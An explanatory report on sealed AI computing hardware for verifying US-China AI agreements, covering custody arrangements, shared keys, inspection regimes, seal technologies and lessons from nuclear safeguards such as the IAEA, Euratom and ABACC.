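# Shared custody, inspection and dispute settlement for sealed AI computing hardware

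## Sealed AI hardware and the states that would check it

Sealed artificial intelligence (AI) computing hardware is data-center equipment inside a closed boundary that nobody should be able to open without leaving a trace. Some proposals would use it in agreements between rival states, above all the United States and China, to limit their AI development and let each other check that they had done so. The hardware would keep running on the territory of a host state, and an inspecting state would have the right to examine it, directly or through an agency. Such an agreement has to specify who holds the hardware, who applies and reads the seals, how often inspectors come, and what happens if they find a broken seal or are refused entry. No such arrangement for AI hardware appears in public sources, but there are engineering proposals, which can be tested against the record of nuclear safeguards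 and arms-control inspection.

### Why the checks would fall on hardware

A developer trains an AI model by running a long computation over a large amount of data, which adjusts the model's internal numbers until it performs well. The largest training runs occupy thousands of specialised chips, called accelerators, for months. The finished model is a file, which a state can copy, rename and carry out of a building on a disk. Chips are harder to hide because they draw a great deal of power and an inspector can count them. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) treat accelerators as the natural place to anchor promises about AI because frontier work needs so many of them and their supply chain is highly concentrated.

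A state that restrains itself while its rival secretly carries on may end up at a disadvantage, so neither is likely to hold back without evidence that the other is doing the same. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide this evidence into two parts. The inspecting state must know that the declared uses of large-scale computing comply with the rules, and that there are no undeclared uses, whether in known data centers or hidden ones. Sealed enclosures can help only at known sites. A host that can build a secret data center has little reason to tamper with the hardware its rival is watching, so any regime of enclosures also depends on someone tracking chips from the factory to the site.

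Rival states cannot rely on the chips to report on themselves. Many chips already have security features that can produce a signed statement of what software is running, and a company renting machines from a supplier it trusts can reasonably rely on that statement. Between rivals, the inspecting state would have to wonder whether a chip made by the host's industry was signing false statements, and the host would have to wonder whether a chip made by the inspecting state's industry was leaking secrets. Opening the chip would not settle these doubts, because researchers have demonstrated sabotage that alters only the chemical doping of a few transistors, adds no circuitry, and is very hard to find even with an electron microscope. In decades of work on electronics for nuclear verification, the only devices both sides could trust were extremely simple.

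This is why the proposals turn to physical boundaries. Two hostile engineering teams can agree about a wall, a lid and a short list of cables far more easily than about billions of transistors. But an enclosure only protects hardware against later changes, so a chip sabotaged before it was sealed in remains sabotaged. To trust the hardware's original state, the two sides need other methods, such as destructively testing randomly selected parts, or using duplicate devices from each side whose outputs must agree.

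### How large an enclosure, and what it protects

An enclosure can be a single server, the metal chassis that holds a handful of accelerators with their processors and memory. It can also be a rack, which is a cabinet of servers wired together, or a pod, which is a group of racks that work as one cluster. A shipping container can hold several racks with their power and cooling, and arrives at a site as one closed unit. The largest enclosure is the data center, with its walls as the boundary. Some designs work at a smaller scale than the server. Petrie and Aarne consider protection at the level of the chip package, though they add that a larger enclosure may still be necessary to keep tools away from the chip's surface.

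The size of the sealed enclosure matters mainly because of cables and repairs. Accelerators in a training run exchange intermediate results continually. If each server is sealed separately, the most informative traffic runs through cables outside the seals, where someone could splice into or reroute them. Small enclosures therefore need encrypted links between them, or a monitor on every link. Sealing a whole pod or building keeps that traffic inside, so only a few outgoing lines need watching. But replacing a failed fan or power supply then means opening the enclosure that holds all the hardware, and the inspecting state must account for each technician's visit. Sealing each server separately limits a repair to a few chips but requires many more seals.

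The boundary encloses the accelerators and the devices that observe them. The most important of these devices is the network tap, which copies the traffic between machines so that someone can later compare it with what the host declared. Others are analog sensors such as power meters. Protecting these devices is the main reason for closing the box. If a host ran a second cable around a tap, the tap's record would be accurate but worthless, because the forbidden traffic would never pass through it. An intact boundary is evidence that no such cable exists.

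A rack could therefore stay sealed for a year and spend that year on a forbidden training run. Only the monitor can provide evidence about whether it did, and the seal helps inspectors judge whether to trust the monitor. The boundary also protects the host, because its models, code and customer data stay inside and only agreed signals leave.

### Tamper-evident and tamper-proof

Interference with a tamper-evident enclosure leaves a trace that an inspector can find. A tamper-proof enclosure prevents interference, or disables the hardware when it detects any. Tamper-proofing is a much more ambitious goal, and whether an agreement needs it depends on what the host promises.

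Petrie and Aarne argue that tamper evidence is enough to verify what accelerators have done, provided that nobody could tamper with a large number of devices undetected. To guarantee what accelerators will do, they argue, the enclosure must also be able to trigger a response that permanently disables the accelerator before an attacker can get round the rules or extract secret keys. The difference matters because adversaries may cheat covertly or openly. A covert cheat wants to keep the benefits of the agreement while breaking it, so it must avoid leaving a trace. An adversary that has decided to leave the agreement can cut every seal openly and have all its chips working and unmonitored the next morning, and tamper evidence would only warn its rival.

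A violator can expect to lose more than it gains from covert cheating when *p* × *L* exceeds *G*, where *p* is the probability that the violation is discovered, *L* is the loss the violator then suffers, and *G* is the expected gain. If the loss would be four times the expected gain, any detection probability above one in four is enough, so the enclosure need not be perfect. But the condition depends heavily on *L*, which is a political quantity. A violator who can pass off a broken seal as an accident faces a much smaller loss than the formula assumes.

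I doubt that a host would agree that a tamper-proof box is simply the better box and that states should buy it if they can.

A device that destroys accelerators when it detects an intrusion will sometimes respond to a false alarm, and a rival who learned how to trigger it could attack the host's whole computing fleet. Petrie and Aarne require false alarms to be rare. Baker and colleagues urge caution with any verification mechanism that is also an enforcement tool, and suggest requiring several parties to approve an enforcement action.

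Neither kind of enclosure can be ordered yet. Petrie and Aarne list a tamper-evident enclosure as the first project in their future research programme, and Baker and colleagues list the design and manufacture of tamper-proof server enclosures as an open problem. An attacker can also buy copies of an enclosure and practise on them in private for as long as they like.

### What the main proposals assume

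Petrie and Aarne's system, flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG), requires the most of the sealed hardware. An auditable guarantee processor checks the accelerator's activity against agreed rules, and a secure enclosure protects both from physical attack. In the stronger version, the processor sits in the accelerator's data path, for instance in place of the card that connects it to the network, so nobody has to rely on the accelerator to report its own activity accurately. The rules can change only if enough of the parties named in advance approve, which amounts to shared control of keys.

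The timetable is the weak point. Petrie and Aarne want deployment by 2027, but they estimate that a version built into the accelerator would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older hardware in frontier work, counted from the day a manufacturer starts. Even if a manufacturer had started when they published in April 2025, the shortest estimate would run to the end of 2028. That leaves devices fitted to existing machines, which are quicker to deploy but easier for an attacker to separate from the accelerator, so they depend more on the enclosure. Changes to firmware, the low-level code stored on the chip, would be quicker still but would inherit any physical weaknesses the chip already has.

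Baker and colleagues spread the burden over six layers of verification:

- security features built into AI chips
- network taps, with analysis of what they record
- analog sensors, with analysis of what they record
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews of personnel
- national intelligence activities

The layers are largely independent, and a full version of any one could in principle verify compliance alone. They differ greatly in the physical security they need. The taps and sensors depend on vetted devices that the host cannot alter, and on small computing clusters, secured by both sides, to analyse the results, while whistleblowing needs no enclosure. In a working paper that drew on 18 expert interviews and had not been peer reviewed, Baker and colleagues judge that the chip-based and device-based layers will probably remain open to circumvention until research makes substantial progress.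 The layers that rely on people could start sooner, but how well they work depends on how many accomplices a violation needs and how loyal they are. On this view, sealed hardware is one of several sources of evidence, and a state need not rely on it alone.

A low-trust design for verifying computing work gives up the search for a chip that both rivals trust. It works in steps:

1. Simple taps copy the traffic leaving a group of servers and compute hashes of it. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the data change.
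2. The inspecting state receives the hashes and nothing else. The host keeps the underlying data, or the means to reproduce them.
3. Later the inspecting state picks some of the hashes at random, and the host must feed the matching data into a closed evaluation room on its own site.
4. Computers in the room check that the data fit the hashes, rerun samples of the work, and release only an answer in a form agreed beforehand.

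Each side supplies its own processors, and their results must match. The only parts both sides must be able to inspect are passive ones, such as optical splitters and one-way links, which contain no logic that could hide a trick.

The scheme avoids the need to trust the chips, but its taps must be protected from tampering because they sit in the host's building for months, within reach of the host's engineers. Seals and cameras help, as do components whose random physical flaws serve as a fingerprint. The design assumes that no passive device will stop a top intelligence service in the near future, so it also calls for continuous watch by cameras, sensors or vetted guards of mixed backgrounds. The targets, which nobody has yet met in the field, are installation within months and a cost below a tenth of the monitored hardware's, ideally below a hundredth.

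The proposals disagree on whether the hardware can be left unattended. If a FlexHEG enclosure worked as intended, inspectors could visit occasionally and check it for traces of tampering. If seals are as unreliable as the low-trust design assumes, a person or device has to keep watch between visits. The cautious assumption is better supported for now, since even advocates of self-protecting enclosures say they still need to be developed.

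### The nuclear model and the state of diplomacy

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957 and based in Vienna, is the intergovernmental body that inspects civil nuclear programmes. A safeguards agreement is a treaty between the IAEA and a state, under which the state declares its nuclear material and IAEA inspectors check the declarations by measurement. The inspectors rely on seals and cameras between visits. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires its members without nuclear weapons to enter into a safeguards agreement.

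No governments are publicly negotiating anything comparable for AI. The United States and China held a first dialogue on AI during trade consultations in September 2026, according to the Chinese commerce ministry's statement in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington that month, they agreed to continue the dialogue in November and to open a communication channel for AI-related incidents. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) describes the dialogue's purpose as exchanging views on risks and benefits. President Trump meanwhile told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that he was not looking to open up its work to China, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

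The November summit in Shenzhen produced warmer language but little text. Trump said on 20 November that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, but WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026) found no details of their content or of when the two sides would negotiate them. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the presidents had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes this understanding, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. No report has surfaced of a separate November session of the dialogue. The dialogue's known results are an agreed incident channel and a promise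 of guardrails.

An incident channel falls far short of inspecting sealed hardware, because it carries only what each government decides to tell the other. Inspection is for cases where one government does not believe the other. Even to set up the channel, both countries would first need domestic rules obliging companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other, according to Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. In the same article, Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, judged that September's limited results might already be close to the most the relationship could support.

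Other moves have divided the two countries. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and that China objected. Trump also said he would not allow American companies to build data centers abroad. If that became policy, it would hinder any plan to place American hardware on neutral ground.

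### An example: 1,000 sealed racks

A single invented case makes the proposals easier to compare. State A hosts a data center with 1,000 sealed racks. Each rack holds 72 accelerators, and each accelerator performs 10^15 useful operations (elementary arithmetic steps) a second. State B is A's rival and has the right to inspect. State C is a third party that both can tolerate. The agreement between A and B forbids undeclared training runs above 10^25 operations. These figures are illustrative and don't come from any treaty or measurement.

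The site has 72,000 accelerators and performs 7.2 × 10^19 operations a second. At that rate, 10^25 operations take about 139,000 seconds, or 39 hours. A smaller group of racks takes proportionally longer, assuming the racks work together without loss of efficiency.

| Racks used for the forbidden run | Time to reach 10^25 operations |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | about 39 hours |
| 100 | about 16 days |
| 54 | about 30 days |
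| 10 | about 161 days |
| 1 | about 4.4 years |

A violator would thus have to steal a few dozen racks, rather than one, to gain much from breaking this agreement. B can miss some stolen chips, but it must notice the loss of some tens of racks within weeks, or of ten within about five months. The amount of inspection work depends on where the enclosure boundary is. Enclosing each rack gives 1,000 enclosures to check, while enclosing each server gives 18,000 if each rack contains 18 servers of four accelerators. A boundary at the outer wall gives one very large enclosure, with people going in and out all day.

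A can also cheat without theft. It can leave every rack sealed and in place, declare ordinary work, and give 5 percent of the site's capacity to the forbidden run, which then passes 10^25 operations in about 32 days. B needs the taps, the sensors or an informant to detect the run.

The rule itself could also let A avoid the limit by training in stages. A could train a model for 6 × 10^24 operations, stop, and later resume from the saved file for another 6 × 10^24. Each stage falls below the limit, but the finished model has used 1.2 × 10^25 operations in total. Unless the agreement counts operations across all stages of a model's training, B could verify every number A reports and still find no violation.

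## Custody: who holds the hardware and who can act alone

A rack of accelerators can have a different owner, landlord, operator and custodian. Ownership is legal title, so the owner can sell the rack and bears the loss if it burns. Physical possession belongs to the party whose walls, guards and police surround the rack. Operational control is the power to decide what the rack computes and to switch it off. Custody is the lawful authority to open, move or alter it. Ordinary businesses already divide these powers. For example, a bank can own racks that stand in a data-center company's hall while a software firm runs them from another country.

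Owning hardware in a rival state gives little control over it. If a company from state B owned 100 of the 1,000 racks in state A, A's police would still guard the door and A's engineers would still run the machines, so in a crisis the company could do little more than sue. A right to inspect is not custody either. According to Shea's *The Trilateral Initiative*, the United States placed 10 metric tons of highly enriched uranium and two of plutonium under voluntary IAEA safeguards in 1993, which let inspectors check the material but left the United States free to withdraw it at will.

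Possession matters most because it determines what happens once a state stops caring about the law. Harack, Trager and colleagues point out in *Verification for International AI Governance* that a host can seize any site on its territory by force, even one that foreigners guard like an embassy, and that every verification scheme has to allow for this. Without using force, the host can still limit which people and equipment reach the site, and it can monitor the signals that come out.

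### Host possession under foreign seals

In the simplest arrangement, A owns, houses and runs the racks, and B may seal and inspect them. A gives up only the right to open them alone. The advantages are that A's models and customer data stay at home, B needs no guards or land abroad, and the two states can start with existing data centers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates joint monitoring of a data center's gates as highly feasible in under two years, since the existing fences and cameras would probably suffice if both sides could monitor them. It cites the inspection rules of START, a US-Soviet treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons, as earlier work. Inside the building, foreign inspectors would more likely install their own cameras, pointed at the chips, than use the host's.

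A can take everything by force, and B would then have about 39 hours between the alarm and the end of a forbidden run on all 1,000 racks. If A withdraws lawfully, the inspectors leave and A keeps the hardware.

Strict treaty wording does little to change this. After military attacks on Iran's nuclear facilities in 2025, the IAEA had to negotiate with Iran to resume safeguards work there. According to the IAEA (2026), its Director General told Iran during those talks that nothing could suspend the safeguards agreement.

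Any penalty for leaving therefore has to come from outside the enclosure. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would gather the vast majority of AI chips into declared, monitored facilities, partly so that other parties could disable them more easily if a member persisted in violations. Harack and colleagues think this vulnerability could also be stabilising. Large, known sites would develop models, while sealed shipping containers at locations unknown to the rival would run finished models for the military. A state that began to leave would put its AI development at risk but not its ability to fight, so both sides would have less reason to strike first.

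Such a container would send monitoring data through A's network, which would hide the container's location. If contact lapsed for more than an agreed number of seconds, A would have to bring the container in for reinspection. But if A decided to keep it, A could stop transmitting, and B would not know where to look. Harack and colleagues call the idea highly speculative.

### Joint custody with several locks or keys

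Under joint custody, B adds its own lock to A's, so neither may open a rack alone. A padlock on the door adds little protection, because A can cut it as easily as a seal. A stronger version locks the chip itself, which runs only while it has a valid licence (a signed digital permission with an expiry date). If A takes the rack, the chips will stop working when the licence expires.

Harack and colleagues note that if A issues the licences while B watches, A can leave the agreement with every chip working. If B issues them, A may lose the use of its hardware when it leaves, but B also gains arbitrary power over A's computing while A stays. B could, for example, delay licences during a dispute about tariffs. The best argument for joint custody relies on dividing the key among several parties and requiring an agreed number of them to approve each licence. A then loses its computing if it leaves,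 but no single rival can switch A off.

Standard cryptography can divide a key in this way. If any two of the three parties are to be enough, the secret key is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis, and A, B and C each hold one other point on the line. Any two points determine the line and therefore the key, but a single point is compatible with every possible height. If all three parties are to be required, they use a parabola, which takes three points to determine. Real systems use modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap round like the hours on a clock, so that one point reveals nothing about the key. Rivals would also have to generate the curve jointly, since anyone who drew it alone would know the key, and they should sign each licence through a joint computation that never assembles the key in one place.

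The arrangement is only as strong as the lock on the chip, because after a seizure A could work on the lock in its own laboratories for as long as it wanted. Harack and colleagues think simple locks on racks or groups of racks might be easy to retool, while locks built into the chip might be extremely difficult to get round, depending on their design and maturity.

Shared keys can also protect data. A gateway at the edge of the site can use both states' keys to encrypt everything that leaves, so that neither state can read a copy alone. A host that seized the building by force would get the machines but could not read the files that had already left the site.

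Lawful withdrawal is hard to arrange. If the other key-holders may refuse A licences after it leaves on proper notice, A could lose the use of all its hardware. But if they must release the hardware, the lock only delays A's unrestricted use of it. I expect A's negotiators to spend more time on the withdrawal clause than on the cryptography.

### A neutral site

At a neutral site, neither rival holds the hardware. Harack and colleagues describe a "neutral mutually verified data center" controlled by a third state or an international institution, ideally in a country not strongly aligned with either side. A and B would both verify the building and its equipment, and in normal operation nothing would enter or leave unless both agreed.

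The smallest version would only run checks. A's own data center would send out cryptographic commitments, which are fingerprints of its data like the hashes described earlier. A would later reveal the matching data inside the neutral site, where B's tests would run on it and only the result would come out. The low-trust design keeps this evaluation room on the host's own premises. The reason to move it to state C is that A would bring secret models and B would bring secret tests, which A could learn to evade if it saw them. Harack and colleagues suggest that each side might reserve a right to wipe or destroy the site's memory, because both would fear a physical attack. That right would also let either state halt the checking at any time.

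A more ambitious version would move some of A's and B's working racks to C. A state that quit the agreement would leave those racks behind, and the two rivals could raise the share abroad gradually and in step as confidence grew. In the invented case, though, the share has to be very large before it constrains a violator. If A places 300 of its 1,000 racks in C, the 700 at home still reach 10^25 operations in about 55 hours instead of 39. To slow the forbidden run to about 30 days, A would have to place 946 racks abroad. With a smaller share abroad, A would still lose money and services if it left, which may deter a state that values its commercial computing more than one secret model.

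As the host, C can now do by force whatever A could have done at home. Harack and colleagues respond that a site used only for verification gives its host little power, and that having several sites in different countries would stop any one host from extracting concessions by threatening to close its site. That argument does not apply to a site with hundreds of racks on which A's economy depends. A could achieve little by force, since attacking C would more likely destroy the racks than recover them. If A withdraws, its racks stay in C's hands, so the agreement must specify beforehand whether C returns, locks or destroys them, and a promise to return them would undo most of the commitment.

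Harack and colleagues think construction could plausibly start immediately, but they also name security problems that have no publicly known robust solution.

### Custody by an international agency

An agency with real custody would hold the racks itself, with its own guards, keys and staff. It would rent out computing time or run only approved work. Neither rival would hold the other's machines, a permanent staff could keep records for decades, and states without an AI industry would have some part in oversight.

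Most proposals for an AI agency give it much less than this. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes an International AI Agency that would monitor how states regulate the largest training runs, and would audit data centers in a later phase. A companion agreement would let only states with a certified regime import advanced chips. The agency would not hold the hardware, but it could influence who gets more of it. The same import restriction would help protect an agency that did have custody, because a host that seized the agency's racks would get no replacement chips, though this threat is weak against a state that makes its own advanced chips.

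The host can still enter a site on its own territory. The agency would have no army to stop it, and after a withdrawal the agency might have legal title to racks it could no longer reach. Keeping the racks in a third country would avoid this, but it would bring the problems of a neutral site.

States have refused this kind of control before. Under the Baruch Plan, an American proposal of 1946, an international authority would have owned or managed the most dangerous nuclear activities. Ozga (2001) found that in those negotiations states gave up measures they thought desirable for control to protect their economic and political sovereignty. In later regional talks, they saw merit in parts of the plan but often would not make the sacrifices required. The IAEA, which emerged a decade after the plan, inspects nuclear material that others hold. A state that regards AI as the basis of its future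 power is unlikely to be more willing to give up control.

### How many parties must agree to an opening

Joint custody needs a rule for opening an enclosure, whoever has possession of the hardware. Suppose A, B and C each hold a key, and each independently withholds consent to a proper opening 10 percent of the time, through delay, suspicion or a lost message. If all three must agree, a proper opening goes ahead with probability 0.9³ = 0.729, so the rule blocks 27.1 percent of proper openings. If any two are enough, the rule blocks a proper opening only when at least two parties withhold consent, which happens 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8 percent of the time.

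Suppose each party independently has a 5 percent chance of being corrupt, meaning that it would approve an opening it should refuse. If all three parties must approve, the probability that an improper opening is approved is 0.05³, or 0.0125 percent. If two approvals are enough, the probability is 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³, or 0.725 percent, which is 58 times as high.

These results assume that each party decides independently, which an ally does not do. If C always votes as A does, a rule requiring all three votes needs only A and B to agree, and a rule requiring two of three lets A decide alone.

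| | All three must agree | Any two are enough |
|---|---|---|
| Proper openings blocked, all independent | 27.1% | 2.8% |
| Proper openings blocked, C follows A | 19% | 10% |
| Improper openings passed, all independent | 0.0125% | 0.725% |
| Improper openings passed, C follows A | 0.25% | 5% |

Partial loyalty also weakens the two-of-three rule. If C follows A half the time and otherwise decides for itself, about 2.9 percent of improper openings pass, four times the rate when all three parties decide independently. The parties can also lose independence without any alliance. If B and C store their keys in devices from the same manufacturer, one flaw can expose both keys.

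The regime is meant to stop A once it has decided to cheat, but the table also treats that decision as a matter of chance. If A has decided to cheat and B and C are independent, A succeeds 9.75 percent of the time under the two-of-three rule, because it needs only one of them. If C is a loyal ally, A always succeeds. Under the all-three rule, A succeeds 0.25 percent of the time if C is independent and 5 percent if C is an ally, because it still has to corrupt B.

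If C is an ally of B, the opposite danger arises, because the two could jointly authorise opening A's racks over A's objection, for example to copy A's models. A's guards could stop them if the racks were in A's territory, but not if they were in C's.

Requiring all three parties to approve is safer but causes delays. If one request in a hundred is improper, it does better than requiring two of three only when an improper opening is at least about 3,400 times as harmful as a blocked proper one. If A controls C, the threshold falls to about 190. An agreement could therefore accept two of three approvals for minor work if both rivals trust C, and require approval from both A and B for anything that exposes the chips or the monitors, whoever C is.

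A C that both rivals trust may be hard to find. Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* recommends Australia as a contributor to AI verification because it has no frontier laboratories to favour and no frontier programme that could use a rival's secrets. The paper also concedes that Australia's alliance with the United States makes equal trust from Beijing and Washington unlikely, so it places Australia within a multilateral body. If Australia instead held an equal key under a two-of-three rule, it would be the allied C in the table.

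### How inspectorates have shared the work

The European Atomic Energy Community, Euratom, has its own nuclear inspectorate, which checks many of the same plants as the IAEA. For years IAEA inspectors either observed Euratom's inspectors or worked in teams with them, and both arrangements wasted effort. According to Thorstensen and Chitumbo in *Safeguards in the European Union*, the IAEA took more than 300 samples for analysis in the Community in 1990 and Euratom presumably took at least as many, though about half the total would have been enough.

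On 28 April 1992 the IAEA and Euratom agreed on a New Partnership Approach, based on the principle "one job, one person". One inspector from either organisation does a task, subject to quality control, and both organisations use the result. They also share instruments and laboratory capacity. At ordinary power reactors Euratom inspectors can install and remove the sealed camera units alone, because a device on each unit shows where this happened, and the two organisations review the recordings together in Luxembourg. The IAEA's inspection effort in the states concerned fell from about 3,000 person-days a year to about 1,200, though the shutdown of two large plants explains part of the drop.

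The IAEA limited this sharing. In 1992 its Director General, Hans Blix, told its governing board that members would accept a genuine partnership but not a delegation of the agency's tasks, and that the IAEA had to be able to draw its own conclusions. For AI hardware, this would mean B could let C's inspector do a job only if B could later examine the raw record and had its own grounds for trusting the equipment. Euratom and the IAEA were also not adversaries, so rivals would probably keep some duplication that these two could give up.

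Argentina and Brazil are closer to the case of A and B. According to a participant's account in the Institute for Science and International Security's *ABACC*, they at first planned for each country's nuclear commission to inspect the other's facilities directly. In January 1991 they exchanged inventories and lists of facilities, and they began ad hoc inspections before signing a treaty. That July they created a joint body, the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC).

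The joint agency, ABACC, kept the mutual inspection. It sends Brazilian inspectors to Argentine facilities and Argentine inspectors to Brazilian ones, and gives them equipment and metal seals before each mission. Its governing commission has two members from each country, so a majority needs at least one vote from each, according to ABACC's *Annual Report 2024* (2025). The secretariat has six Argentines and six Brazilians, and its two most senior officers swap posts every year. In 2024 the agency carried out 112 inspections and applied 1,265 seals, and it owned 47 of the 80 surveillance cameras in the two countries. ABACC counted 119 inspections in 2025. It has carried out more than 3,500 in total, including over 350 unannounced ones, according to its secretary, Marzo (2025).

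Most of these inspections were joint ones with the IAEA, so the two neighbours are checked by an outside agency as well as by each other. Under a four-party agreement between the two countries and the two agencies, each agency draws its own conclusions while coordinating with the other, according to NTI. The agencies share cameras and measuring systems, an arrangement called "joint use".

ABACC's way of staffing inspections would be awkward to copy. Its inspectors work in the two countries' nuclear industries and join the agency only for particular missions, which ABACC considers an advantage because they know what they are looking at. An engineer from B's AI industry would also understand A's racks well, but he might be able to use what he saw when he returned to his job.

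Russia, the United States and the IAEA ran the Trilateral Initiative from 1996 to 2002 to find a way to put plutonium and uranium from weapons programmes under permanent IAEA monitoring without revealing weapon designs. The United States could withdraw the material it had put under monitoring in 1993, but this material would have to stay. Every available instrument could pick up secrets, so the working group put the instruments behind an "information barrier", which compared each measurement with an agreed threshold and released only a pass or a fail. Shea, who headed the IAEA's office for the initiative, reports that the group worked from the idea that a breakout with about 1 percent of the monitored stock could signal a strategic change. In the invented data center, 1 percent is ten racks, which would need about 161 days for the forbidden run, so a threshold suited to plutonium may not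 suit computing.

By November 2001 the two states were close to a model agreement and had essentially settled the initial arrangements for storage sites at Mayak in Russia and Savannah River in the United States. The working group found no technical problem that would stop the IAEA from doing the job, but nobody ever used the system.

Shea gives mainly political reasons for the initiative's end. Obscure technical differences had slowed the work, and a separate US-Russian plutonium agreement in 2000 drew attention and political momentum away from it. The Bush administration then rejected a disarmament agenda that included support for the initiative, and Putin's government was less enthusiastic about it than its predecessor. Shea says the new administrations called the effort a success and walked away. In *Nuclear Disarmament*, Shea and Rockwood argue that the model agreement could still serve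 as the basis for agreements between the IAEA and nuclear-armed states. The lesson for sealed AI hardware is not to wait for perfect equipment, because political support can run out in the meantime.

### Checking by rivals or by an agency

The nuclear record does not settle whether B should inspect A's racks itself or leave inspections to an agency. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, compared treaties under which the United States and the Soviet Union or Russia inspected each other with the IAEA's inspections of states without nuclear weapons. He found no known major failure in the strongest system of either type, but there were at most a few known attempts at serious violations, so neither system had many chances to fail. An earlier, weaker IAEA system repeatedly missed undeclared facilities because it was designed to concentrate on declared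 sites, and a system in which rivals inspect each other could have the same defect.

Harack and colleagues observe that inspecting states tend to want first-hand evidence, while hosts tend to want an intermediary who can protect their secrets. B's own inspectors have a strong incentive to search thoroughly, and B's government will believe them, but they also have a strong incentive to spy, and other countries may dismiss their accusations as partisan. The Lowy Institute adds that a checker with its own laboratories might be lenient when inspecting those laboratories.

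An agency suffers less from these conflicts of interest and becomes more useful as more states join, but it depends on the governments it serves. According to Baker, the IAEA relies on voluntary tips from national intelligence agencies to find secret facilities. The IAEA was nominally an equal partner in the Trilateral Initiative, yet it learned of the other two partners' plutonium agreement only when they had almost finished negotiating it.

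For two rivals, A and B, the Argentine-Brazilian model looks better than relying only on mutual inspection or only on an outside agency. A and B would inspect each other's racks, a joint secretariat would plan the visits and keep the equipment, and an outside agency would attend with the right to reach its own findings. B would then have evidence it believed, and other governments would have evidence from someone other than B. However, A would have to admit two sets of foreign inspectors to its most sensitive buildings. Argentina and Brazil accepted this for civil nuclear plants after they had decided to open their programmes to each other.

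## Seals: who applies them and what an intact one proves

B's inspectors will be away from A's racks for most of the year under any of these custody arrangements. When they return, seals can help them find out whether somebody opened a rack in the meantime. A seal has almost no strength, and a guard with wire cutters could remove the IAEA's ordinary metal seal in seconds. But he should not be able to close the rack again with the same seal or a copy good enough to pass inspection.

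### The life of one seal

The IAEA has used its copper and brass metal cap seal since the 1960s, according to its *Small device big effect*. The seal has a base, a cap and a loop of stranded wire. A factory makes thousands to the same drawing, so each seal needs a feature that the factory could not reproduce. The inner surfaces of the cap and base carry unique markings, including fine random scratches, which the IAEA records before the seal goes into use. Each seal also has a number, but the markings matter more because anyone could stamp the same number on a copy.

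The inspecting side has to keep the seal in its possession from then until an inspector attaches it. IAEA inspectors carry seals in their luggage. If A's agents took one for a night, they could study its markings and try to make a copy. If they succeeded, the record on file would match both seals. B could reduce this risk by bringing more seals than it needs and choosing at the last moment which one goes on which rack.

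To attach the seal, the inspector threads the wire around whatever is to stay closed, brings both ends into the base and snaps on the cap. Seals can secure things other than doors. In August 1967, for example, the inspector Georges Rubinstein sealed a valve at a fuel processing plant in West Valley, New York (IAEA, 2022). Both sides should be present when a rack is sealed. A's engineer can then see that B's inspector attaches a seal and does nothing else, and both can sign a record of the seal's number, its position and the time.

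At a later visit, the inspector checks the seal in place, examining its wire and body for damage. The IAEA also treats examining the item's enclosure as part of verifying a seal. An intact seal on the front door does not rule out entry through a hole cut in the back panel.

The inspector then cuts the wire, attaches a new seal and takes the old one to IAEA headquarters in Vienna, where staff compare its inner markings with the record. The result arrives only after the visit. In the invented data center, 54 racks could finish a forbidden run in about 30 days, so if the laboratory took several weeks, B might learn of a violation too late to stop it.

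### The main types and how many the IAEA uses

This delay is one reason the IAEA developed a replacement, the field-verifiable passive seal. A passive seal needs no power. According to Nuclear Engineering International, when inspectors attach the new seal, they photograph it three times using a special lens and light, then send the photographs to the IAEA with the seal's location. At the next visit they take new photographs and compare them with the old ones. *The Process Of Developing A New Passive Seal For Safeguards Use* (Enders, Baird and colleagues, 2021) lists faster results for inspectors as one of the new seal's advantages.

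An active seal has its own power supply. The IAEA's electronic seals monitor a loop of optical fibre and record the time of any opening. Inspectors who find a cut metal seal know only that someone cut it since the last visit.

| Type | Construction | How inspectors check it | Use at the IAEA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metal cap | Wire loop in a copper and brass body | By eye on site, then in the laboratory | Gradually giving way to the field-verifiable seal |
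| Passive fibre-optic | Bundle of fibres with a random pattern at the ends | By comparing photographs of the pattern | One of several passive types |
| Electronic | Fibre loop with a battery and a memory | By reading the stored events | Older model giving way to a new one |
| Field-verifiable passive | Aluminium and polycarbonate, with an etched pattern | By comparing photographs on site | Gradually replacing the metal cap |

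The new electronic model is the Active Universal Asymmetric Seal. In its August 2025 safeguards report, the IAEA said the seal was at eight facilities in four states and the design of a wireless version was complete. "Asymmetric" refers to cryptography in which the key that checks a message cannot be used to create one. This would be useful between rivals, because A could confirm what a seal had reported to B without being able to forge a report.

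The IAEA reports that it verified 27,900 seals in 2021 and 26,000 in 2023, the latest year for which it gives a total. These totals include seals on nuclear material, important plant equipment and the agency's own instruments, and may differ from the number of seals in place. Most seals have historically been passive. Around 2006, the agency issued about 30,000 passive seals and 2,000 active ones a year.

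A data center could need seals on a similar scale. Four seals on each of its 1,000 racks, for the two doors, the top plate and the cable entry, would total 4,000. If each of its 18,000 servers had one seal instead, a single full check would cover about 69 percent as many seals as the IAEA verified worldwide in 2023.

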